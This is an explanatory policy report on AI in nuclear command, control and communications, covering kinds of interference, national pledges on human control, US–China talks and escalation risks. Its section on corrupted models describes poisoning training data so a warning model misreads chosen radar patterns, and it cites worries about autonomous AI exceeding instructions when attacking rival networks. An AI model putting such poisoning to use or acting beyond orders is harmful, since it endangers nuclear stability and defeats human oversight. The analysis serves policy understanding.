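# Tacit and declared restraint from interfering with AI systems tied to nuclear weapons

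## Which AI systems are tied to nuclear weapons, and what counts as interfering with them?

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and each needs to detect an attack, decide how to respond and get orders to its forces. Several are introducing artificial intelligence (AI) into that work or studying how they might. Most of this AI is machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A rival could spy on such software, disrupt it or secretly alter it. As a result, a government might miss a real attack or believe in one that is not happening. This risk raises the question of whether nuclear powers could come to leave one another's systems alone, and whether they would do so tacitly or by declaration.

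A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, whether or not it is written down or set in law. Tacit restraint means holding back in the expectation that a rival will do the same, without any stated agreement. Declared restraint is restraint that states announce, whether alone, in parallel, or through a joint statement or treaty. A non-interference pledge is a promise to leave a rival's protected systems alone. A human-control pledge is a government's promise that humans will decide on the use of its own nuclear weapons. A government could make either pledge and refuse the other, though the two are easily confused because both concern AI and nuclear weapons.

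### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The American version is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five jobs the Pentagon assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and managing them, which includes training and maintenance.

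A missile attack would be handled roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch within minutes of lift-off, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile in mid-course. A warning system combines the satellite and radar data, and the president and military leaders receive an assessment of whether an attack is under way. If the president orders a response, command posts on the ground or in the air send the message over land lines, radio and satellite links to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in this network, and a forecast of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 to 2034. The network was built piece by piece from the 1950s on. Much of the equipment is old, and newer software comes in as it is replaced.

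The design must meet two conflicting demands, known together as the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, even over a badly damaged network, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without that order or by accident. A network that passes orders on fast and with few checks makes an ordered launch more reliable but an unauthorised or accidental one more likely, and every added lock does the reverse. An AI system that handles warnings or orders can fail either way, by blocking an ordered launch or by contributing to one that should never happen. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities.

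Far less is public about the other eight states. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe NC3 structures as opaque and say they differ widely between countries. In China, "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to force management. Two governments could therefore sign a statement about "NC3" and mean different things by it.

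### Where AI is in use, and where it is planned

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) points out. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to get a launch order through if its leaders were dead. Its early-warning system, Oko, was partly automated by 1983, when a malfunction produced a false report of incoming American missiles. Machine learning is newer, and there is little public information about its use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, states that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. Most of the information released since then is about the United States, mainly its plans.

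Among AI systems tied to nuclear weapons, those for early warning are the best documented. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American radars already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks, judging each object by features such as its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that a trained model is now part of the process that warns a president of an attack. Other ideas that Agahi describes, such as matching a suspected launch against known infrared signatures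 or spotting a faulty sensor by its odd readings, are still only possibilities.

The evidence on AI for intelligence fusion and planning consists largely of statements of intent. Admiral Rich Correll took over US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear operations, in December 2025. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports his view that the military must fuse its space-based sensors and intelligence sources, and that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would and provide wargaming and decision-support tools at the strategic level. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines decision-support systems as those that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. Correll also said that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, and that AI will not replace humans for key decisions.

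Outside observers have to infer how far the plans have progressed. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to general planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in conventional operations in Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* interprets contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks as signs that the same technology is on its way to the nuclear arsenal, above all to predict a launch and stop it beforehand. That interpretation is reasonable, but no official confirms it in the article. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US arms control officials, likewise presents AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

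Scharre and Depp describe AI as already being introduced in only one area, the defence of NC3 networks. They name no system and give no date. If they are right, this use deserves more attention than it gets, because a tool that guards a network needs access to much of its traffic, and a rival who could corrupt that tool would gain a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI may well help to predict when parts of missiles and warheads will fail, or to choose a cruise missile's flight path long before any conflict. Both uses are plausible, but neither has been publicly confirmed.

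There is even less evidence about systems outside the United States. Su and colleagues find that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning. China is thought to be fielding a layered network of radars and satellites that could support launching on warning, meaning before enemy warheads land, and some analysts think India is moving in the same direction. No public evidence directly links AI to either effort.

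### Four degrees of connection

A nuclear-enmeshed AI system is one whose failure or corruption could change whether nuclear weapons are used, withheld or believed to be usable. The definition depends on a system's effects, regardless of where it is housed. Staff in nuclear headquarters almost certainly write reports with autocomplete software, but its failure would not affect any of these outcomes. An analysis tool at an intelligence agency a thousand miles away might have a large effect on decisions about nuclear use if it failed.

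The AI systems most closely tied to nuclear weapons are those inside NC3 itself. These would include software that sorts real missile tracks from false ones, if the Space Force put it into the operational warning system, and a model that protects the network carrying launch orders. An error in these systems would reach decision-makers within minutes, with few people in between to catch it.

Other AI systems are outside NC3 but supply it with data. This group is broad. Cortino and Murphy report that the Pentagon's account of situation monitoring includes sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. A model that summarises intercepted messages or foreign newspapers could therefore influence a judgement about whether a rival is preparing to strike, although the people who run it may never think of it as nuclear.

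Other systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an arrangement specialists call entanglement. Some American missile-warning radars also support missile defence. The hardened satellites of the Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces, and the Congressional Research Service notes that defence officials have discussed integrating the two command systems further. AI that manages traffic on such a satellite network, or sifts the radar data, would support both functions, so a rival who attacked it to win a conventional battle would also hit the nuclear function.

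The loosest tie is partial dependence on commercial models or data centres. NC3 communications already run over a mixture of government and commercial infrastructure, and the Pentagon has looked to commercial systems for future improvements. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that STRATCOM has invited businesses and universities to work with its NC3 centre under a joint research agreement. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, add that the nuclear weapons enterprise is so vast that some of its contractors or subcontractors will probably adopt AI. This evidence makes dependence on a commercial model likely sooner or later, but it does not document a current case. The Congressional Research Service, for instance, names no commercial AI model or data centre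 on which NC3 relies today.

The boundaries between these groups are blurred, and a system can move into a group closer to the weapons as its users come to rely on it. A data-fusion tool built to help intelligence analysts becomes part of the warning system once warning officers start to wait for its output. Deciding which of the four groups deserve protection is a separate and harder problem, because a rule that covered every supplier's data centre would put much of a rival's economy off limits.

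### What counts as interference

Interference here means any unauthorised act against an AI system tied to nuclear weapons, from covert spying inside the system to physical attack. The most useful way to classify these acts is by the condition in which they leave the system.

| Kind of interference | What the intruder does | Condition of the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Copies data, designs or the model itself | Works as before |
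| Planting dormant access | Leaves a hidden way back in, for later use | Works as before, until the intruder acts |
| Disruption | Blocks, slows or shuts down the system or its links | Visibly degraded or silent |
| Feeding false inputs | Supplies the system with untrue data | Sound in itself, but working on a false picture |
| Corrupting training data or models | Changes what the model has learned | Runs normally and gives wrong answers in some or all cases |
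| Physical attack | Damages sensors, satellites, cables or computers | Partly or wholly destroyed |

Physical attack counts as interference, though it isn't specific to AI, because a model can't work without the computers that run it and the sensors that supply its data. US intelligence assessments describe Russian and Chinese weapons that could disrupt or destroy American satellites. False inputs also figure in official thinking. Cortino and Murphy include "AI-enabled deception" among the effects that American NC3 must withstand, along with cyberattack and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

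The first two rows are the most difficult. An intruder who gains access to read data can often use that access to do more, and a government that discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell which was intended. That uncertainty could by itself escalate a crisis. States also spy on one another constantly, so any rule against spying would require them to give up a routine practice.

### Why a corrupted model differs from a broken radio link

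When someone jams a radio link, the operator hears noise or nothing, so the crew knows to switch to another channel. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have duplicate routes for this purpose, with satellites to back up land lines and an airborne command post to back up the one on the ground. This design depends on people knowing which links or command posts they have lost.

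A machine-learning model offers no such signal. During training it adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples it has seen. Afterwards it applies those values to new inputs. Suppose an intruder has altered the examples, so that a certain pattern of radar returns carries the label "harmless" when it ought to read "missile". The parameters settle in slightly different places. The model still starts up, still sorts nearly everything correctly, and gives the wrong answer when that pattern appears. Nobody can find the fault by looking inside, because, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains, a person examining the parameters cannot in general turn them back into rules that make sense. With ordinary software an engineer can at least in principle follow the path from input to output. (Ordinary software can be subverted quietly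 too. The difference is in what an inspection can achieve.)

The remaining option is to test the outputs, which requires known correct answers to compare them with. Many tasks provide plenty of these. Predictions of when a missile part will wear out can be checked whenever somebody opens the missile, and rocket launches for testing or space flight give a warning model some practice at recognising rockets. But there is no set of real cases for the most important judgement, whether a nuclear attack is under way, and Su and colleagues report a common worry that even nuclear crises have been too few to train a system on. A model could therefore perform well on everyday inputs for years while an error in that judgement went undetected.

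Those years of good results also lead people to trust the model. People tend to defer to a computer's conclusions, a habit known as automation bias, and a crisis leaves little time to resist that habit or audit the model. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister cited by Su and colleagues.

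This danger remains a possibility; Su and colleagues write that corrupted training data could skew a system's advice and that a cyber operation could corrupt the data deliberately, but they report no such operation against a nuclear force. It would also be difficult, because the intruder would have to reach the data or the model, and the change would have to survive the owner's tests. American warning practice adds another defence, called dual phenomenology, in which an assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. A rival who corrupted the model behind one source would still have to contend with the other.

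The value of that defence depends on where the AI sits. If separate models handle the infrared and radar data and people compare the results, false data in one stream shows up as a disagreement. If a single model fuses both streams and produces one assessment, the sources stop being independent once they enter it. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then received realistic data for a full attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the attack for real, because exposing the error required someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

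## What have nuclear-armed states promised so far?

Nearly everything nuclear-armed states have promised about AI since 2022 concerns their own arsenals. The human-control pledge, the non-interference pledge and a ban on autonomous attacks are separate promises. The ban would commit a state never to let an AI independently start an attack on a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

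Only a non-interference pledge would rule out a cyber operation to corrupt the training data of a rival's missile-warning model. If an officer ordered one, humans in both countries would still decide whether to launch, so both governments would have kept the human-control pledge. The operation would not break a ban on autonomous attacks either, because no AI would have acted without orders.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed some form of pledge to keep humans in control. A ban on autonomous attacks is mainly a proposal from experts, although an unwritten understanding between two presidents may come close to one. No official text made public by late November 2026 appears to contain a pledge not to interfere with AI tied to nuclear weapons. The UN's voluntary norms for cyber operations cover only critical infrastructure in general.

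### Promises about one's own weapons

The best-known human-control pledge dates from November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes their endorsement of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a change for China, because GZERO's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that two months earlier China had stayed out of an international declaration with a similar promise, and that the White House had already disclosed that Beijing had refused to make one.

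The Lima statement is narrow. *AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that it refers only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the integration of AI into NC3. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the statement as a non-binding consensus but expresses more concern about AI that gives leaders false confidence in their information. A president could personally order a launch because a corrupted model had reported an attack without violating the statement.

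In August 2022 America, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and intelligence on which a leader would rely. But the promise applies only to the three states' own procedures, and an officer who merely reads a model's assessment and passes it on might count as "involvement". Britain had already promised in June 2022 to keep political control in human hands "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for using AI in those systems.

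The United States has promised under both Biden and Trump to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. The Biden administration made the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. For weapons in general, the Pentagon uses the phrase to mean that a human operator must select and authorise the targets. Congress then wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In its May 2026 report for the NPT review conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop in all cases, both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for executing them.

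Other countries took up the three powers' wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document that repeats that wording. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

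The United States had earlier supported the REAIM process, but both it and China declined to join the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. An opinion article, RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), puts the number of signatories at 35. The United States repeated its own human-control pledge three months later, so its refusal in Spain probably had little to do with nuclear launch decisions.

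In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it regards human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint. But it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia assigned human judgement "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top leaders. The English wording of both documents comes from unofficial machine translation, so fine distinctions in it may be unreliable.

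China usually speaks about weapons in general. Its November 2025 arms control white paper called for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. A defence ministry spokesman repeated this position in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), and China's delegation had stated it in Spain the month before. Read generously, "all relevant weapons systems" could include software that attacks a rival's NC3, but the wording doesn't mention such software. Even if it were included, a human could still order it to attack.

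India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan has written to the UN that it supports this principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it, but that statement does not describe Pakistan's own procedures. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which would make a public pledge about their use awkward.

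Together, these statements form what the Arms Control Association calls a "broad but loose consensus". In July 2026, the association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. That autumn, its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

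The nuclear-armed states seem not to have supported an attempt to turn the consensus into a UN text. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls for exclusively human control over nuclear command systems and rejects strikes that AI starts on its own, according to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site. The site reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source for a vote. Its report has no roll call and does not separate votes against from abstentions, so it cannot establish how any one government voted. If the report is right, the resolution's scope may explain the lack of support, because control over whole command systems is a larger commitment than control over the decision to launch.

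Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is more optimistic. He considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now but says countries broadly agree on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control, according to the South China Morning Post. The pledges are narrower than that. They reserve certain decisions and actions for humans but leave governments free to use AI for warning, analysis and network defence, as several plan to do.

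### The American–Chinese dialogue and incident channel

While these pledges accumulated, Washington and Beijing were slow to start regular talks about AI. China raised the subject when Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted the following May that no further discussions had taken place. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations down to working level, where experts could deal with details. Later that month the two presidents met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records. (CISS is Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

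At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to open a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The American text calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for it. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

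The two governments' announcements about the dialogue and the channel contain none of the three promises. The channel would let one government explain an incident to the other, which could help the victim judge who was responsible, but it does not oblige either government to refrain from causing one. The announcements also do not define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

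Experience with older hotlines gives some reason for doubt. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. An incident involving a nuclear warning system could leave the two sides only minutes to act.

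Expectations for the November meeting were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What came out of Shenzhen

Xi hosted two sets of talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, one with Trump alone and one with Trump and Vladimir Putin. Before the summit, Pravda.Ru had relayed a report that the three powers were seeking an agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use in human hands. The declaration they issued, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no such agreement. Its four points cover UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum, limits on the International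 Criminal Court, and nuclear risk. On nuclear risk, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear dangers and preventing proliferation. They mentioned neither AI nor cyber operations. The dialogue could take up both, but the declaration does not require it to.

The meeting between Trump and Xi produced an agreement closer to this subject, if Bessent's account is accurate. He described it to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke of "no major military operation" without a human.

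Bessent's phrases differ in scope. If the understanding covers any military decision, it would bar an AI from attacking a rival's NC3 on its own initiative. If it covers only major operations, its reach depends heavily on who decides what is major. A missile strike on a command bunker would surely qualify, but altering a few thousand labels in a training set might not, even though that could do as much harm to a warning system. Either reading would allow an attack ordered by a human.

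The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It mentions neither an agreement on AI nor military decisions. The two accounts do not contradict each other, so the difference may be one of emphasis. But only the American side has described a specific military commitment, and Beijing could later deny having made it without contradicting anything it has published.

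Little had changed by the end of the month. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would work or how compliance would be monitored. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This suggests little appetite for detailed written rules, though it doesn't necessarily rule out a narrow bargain with one rival. The two presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

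### Proposals to stop AI from attacking on its own

Experts have offered more precise wording than governments have. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and CISS have run a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states hold unofficial talks that feed into official policy. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, sets out proposals by two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes both the dialogue and the proposals.

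Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Her rule would still allow humans to start such attacks. It covers only the start of an operation, so unless further terms were added, an AI might choose its own route and targets inside the network once an officer had approved the attack.

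Jiang proposes explicit red lines under which AI would never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Unlike Sisson, he does not expressly reserve humans' right to attack nuclear command systems. But his red line covers only attacks by AI acting autonomously, so it implicitly allows attacks ordered by humans.

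Jiang also wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. That risk exists even within the dialogue. In an exchange its members published in November 2025, Sun Chenghao of the Chinese delegation was willing to accept a human "on the loop" for nuclear command, meaning someone who can intervene but whose approval the system does not need, whereas the American pledge requires a human in the loop. If the rule were extended to Russia, it would also face Moscow's objection to the phrase "meaningful human control".

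In that earlier exchange, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, also made a stricter proposal. Responding to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he suggested supplementing the Biden–Xi statement with a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. This would rule out AI-enabled attacks even if a human ordered them. "Interfere" is also broader than "attack" and could cover feeding in false data or installing a backdoor. The pledge would not restrict human hackers working without AI.

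The table applies each rule to the same target, an AI model inside a rival's nuclear warning system. "Allowed" means only that the rule does not forbid the act.

| Promise or proposal | An AI attacks the model without a human order | A human orders an attack that uses AI | A human orders an attack that uses no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it | Forbidden, at least if the attack counts as major | Allowed | Allowed |
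| Sisson's rule, 2026 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Jiang's red line, 2026 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kahl's pledge, 2025 | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Full non-interference pledge | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Kahl's row includes "probably" because his pledge depends on the verb "use", and a government whose AI attacked without orders could claim that it had never "used" AI for the purpose. Kahl also concedes that outsiders would find it extremely difficult to tell which military platforms contain AI. A victim would presumably have similar trouble telling an AI-assisted intrusion from an ordinary one, so his pledge would be hard to apply even after the victim discovered the attack.

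Kahl's second suggestion amounts to non-interference in a small area. Neither country would use AI to simulate or manipulate communications in official channels between them, including crisis channels, and they would agree on ways to verify text and voices. This would protect conversations between the two governments from forged messages, but it would not protect either side's warning systems.

The Chinese contributions to the exchange were less specific. Sun called for agreement on categories of military AI that are strictly off limits but did not list them. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, treated the Xi–Biden understanding as a valuable precedent, but she used "red lines" to mean the sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate. A diplomat who proposed a red line around nuclear command might therefore need to explain whether it marked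 a subject for agreement or one to avoid.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang, and Track II ideas about nuclear command have failed to reach policy before. Jiang (2026) recalls that the American–Chinese dialogue had called for attention to the entanglement of cyber operations and nuclear systems, but official policy did not reflect this. He describes trust between the two countries on cybersecurity as very low.

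Official talks between the US and China may not address AI-enabled attacks for some time. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments use their dialogue to define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations and other dangers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as more than can reasonably be hoped for in the next phase. A non-interference pledge would go further still, because it would also bind human commanders and intelligence services, whom the other proposals mostly leave free to attack.

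## Why would a rival leave these systems alone?

A government that breaks into a rival's nuclear warning or command networks risks provoking the nuclear strike it most wants to avoid, so it has a selfish reason to stay out. This argument has five steps. First, the rival finds the intruder. Second, it cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Third, it begins to fear that it might be unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Fourth, that fear leads it to do something dangerous before it loses the chance. Fifth, a government considering an intrusion foresees all this and holds back. The first three steps are well reasoned, but the evidence for the last two is mixed.

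### From an intruder to a nuclear crisis

James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, works through most of these steps in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. Escalation is inadvertent when whoever caused it did not expect their act to have that effect. Even an almost innocent act can cause it. In a crisis over disputed territory, for example, one state might enter another's command network only to check that no launch is being prepared. Satellites cannot check this as well, because no practical number of high-resolution satellites could watch one place continuously.

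If the owner's technicians find malicious software in one of these systems, they need time to work out what it can do, and leaders may have to decide how to respond before they finish. Even proof that the software can only copy files would do little to reassure them, because the intruder could send something worse through the same hole until somebody finds and closes it. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by American and Chinese experts, quotes a veteran cyber operator on this point: "when you are in, you are in".

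Knowing that the intruder is a spy would not reassure the owner much either. Stolen data could reveal where mobile missiles are, which an enemy would need to know to destroy them. A state seldom learns whether its camouflage has hidden its missiles from satellites, but when it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that its defences have failed. Acton thinks it might then fear that attacks on its forces were imminent.

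At that point, the state is under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. In the most extreme case, it would try to disarm its opponent first. Acton thinks the state would more likely launch a limited nuclear strike to terrify the opponent into backing down. It might also issue nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles, and either step would make later nuclear use more likely.

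The fear of a disabling cyberattack may be exaggerated. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for a whole nuclear command system fanciful, since states probably keep several overlapping systems and could find non-electronic ways to pass on an order. An attacker could hope for a delay at best. But states act on their own beliefs about how vulnerable their systems are, and those beliefs differ. Two Chinese scholars whom Acton cites report that analysts in China are acutely aware of weaknesses in their country's command system. Russian specialists have disagreed in public. Three of them called Russia's systems isolated and probably safe from cyberattack, while another ranked cyber weapons as probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

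When Acton wrote, the United States did not expect an enemy to be able to disarm it. But if it wrongly concluded during a war that Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might infer that Russia wanted to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike.

A rival's restraint would not remove every danger of this kind. Malware aimed at a conventional network can spread into a nuclear one. The failure of an ageing component can look like sabotage, especially to operators who would otherwise be blamed for it. An intruder may also be someone other than the rival. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States hacked into American military networks, and American officials assumed that Iraq was responsible.

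### What the discovery tells the owner

How alarming an intrusion looks depends on what the owner already suspected. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose the owner takes it for granted that a rival is in its network, either planning an attack or only spying. It finds the intrusion with probability 0.9 if the rival is planning an attack, perhaps because preparing one means tampering with more machines, and with probability 0.3 if the rival is only spying. Let *p* be the owner's belief, before the discovery, that the rival is planning an attack. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the belief afterwards:

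0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary intrusions in calm times and 1,000 in a crisis.

| | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an attack before the discovery | 1% | 30% |
| Planned attacks among 1,000 intrusions | 10 | 300 |
| Planned attacks that the owner finds | 9 | 270 |
| Cases of spying among 1,000 intrusions | 990 | 700 |
| Cases of spying that the owner finds | 297 | 210 |
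| Belief in an attack after the discovery | 9 in 306, or about 3% | 270 in 480, or about 56% |

In calm times, an owner that discovers an intruder is still about 97% confident that it has found a spy. It can expel the intruder, protest and repair the network. In a crisis, the same discovery would lead the owner to judge an attack more likely than not. The discovery triples the odds of an attack in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the owner thought an attack was beforehand.

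A government needs to show restraint before a crisis begins, because dormant software planted in a quiet year may be discovered at the height of one. If it waits until the crisis to decide to keep out, it has already taken that risk and may not be able to withdraw its tools unnoticed.

The weakest assumption is that attackers are three times as easy to find as spies. As Acton notes, attack software planted for later use has to stay hidden, so a careful attacker might be no easier to find than a spy. If both were equally easy to find, the discovery would give no evidence of the intruder's purpose. In a crisis, the belief that the intruder was an attacker would then stay at 30%, which is still frightening for a government responsible for nuclear forces.

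Finding nothing may not reassure the owner either. With the probabilities in the example, a clean search in a crisis would cut the owner's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to about 6%. But if the owner thinks its searches catch only one intruder in ten, whatever the intruder's purpose, its estimate would stay at 30%. Acton argues that a state with a high opinion of its opponent's skill could for this reason conclude that it was under attack when nobody had touched its systems.

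### Threats of a nuclear response

Russia and the United States have both warned that they might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on their command systems. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, English version, 2024), the current Russian doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024, allows for possible nuclear use if an adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause doesn't mention cyber operations or AI, but it isn't limited to attacks with bombs or missiles, so it could cover corrupting a model that Russia relied on to detect an attack.

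*“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kier, Rand and Thies, 2022) quotes an earlier English version that has "attack" where the present one has "actions". The difference may only be one of translation. In both versions, the clause allows nuclear use but does not guarantee it. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the doctrine's principles of deterrence include an adversary's uncertainty about the scale, time and place of their use.

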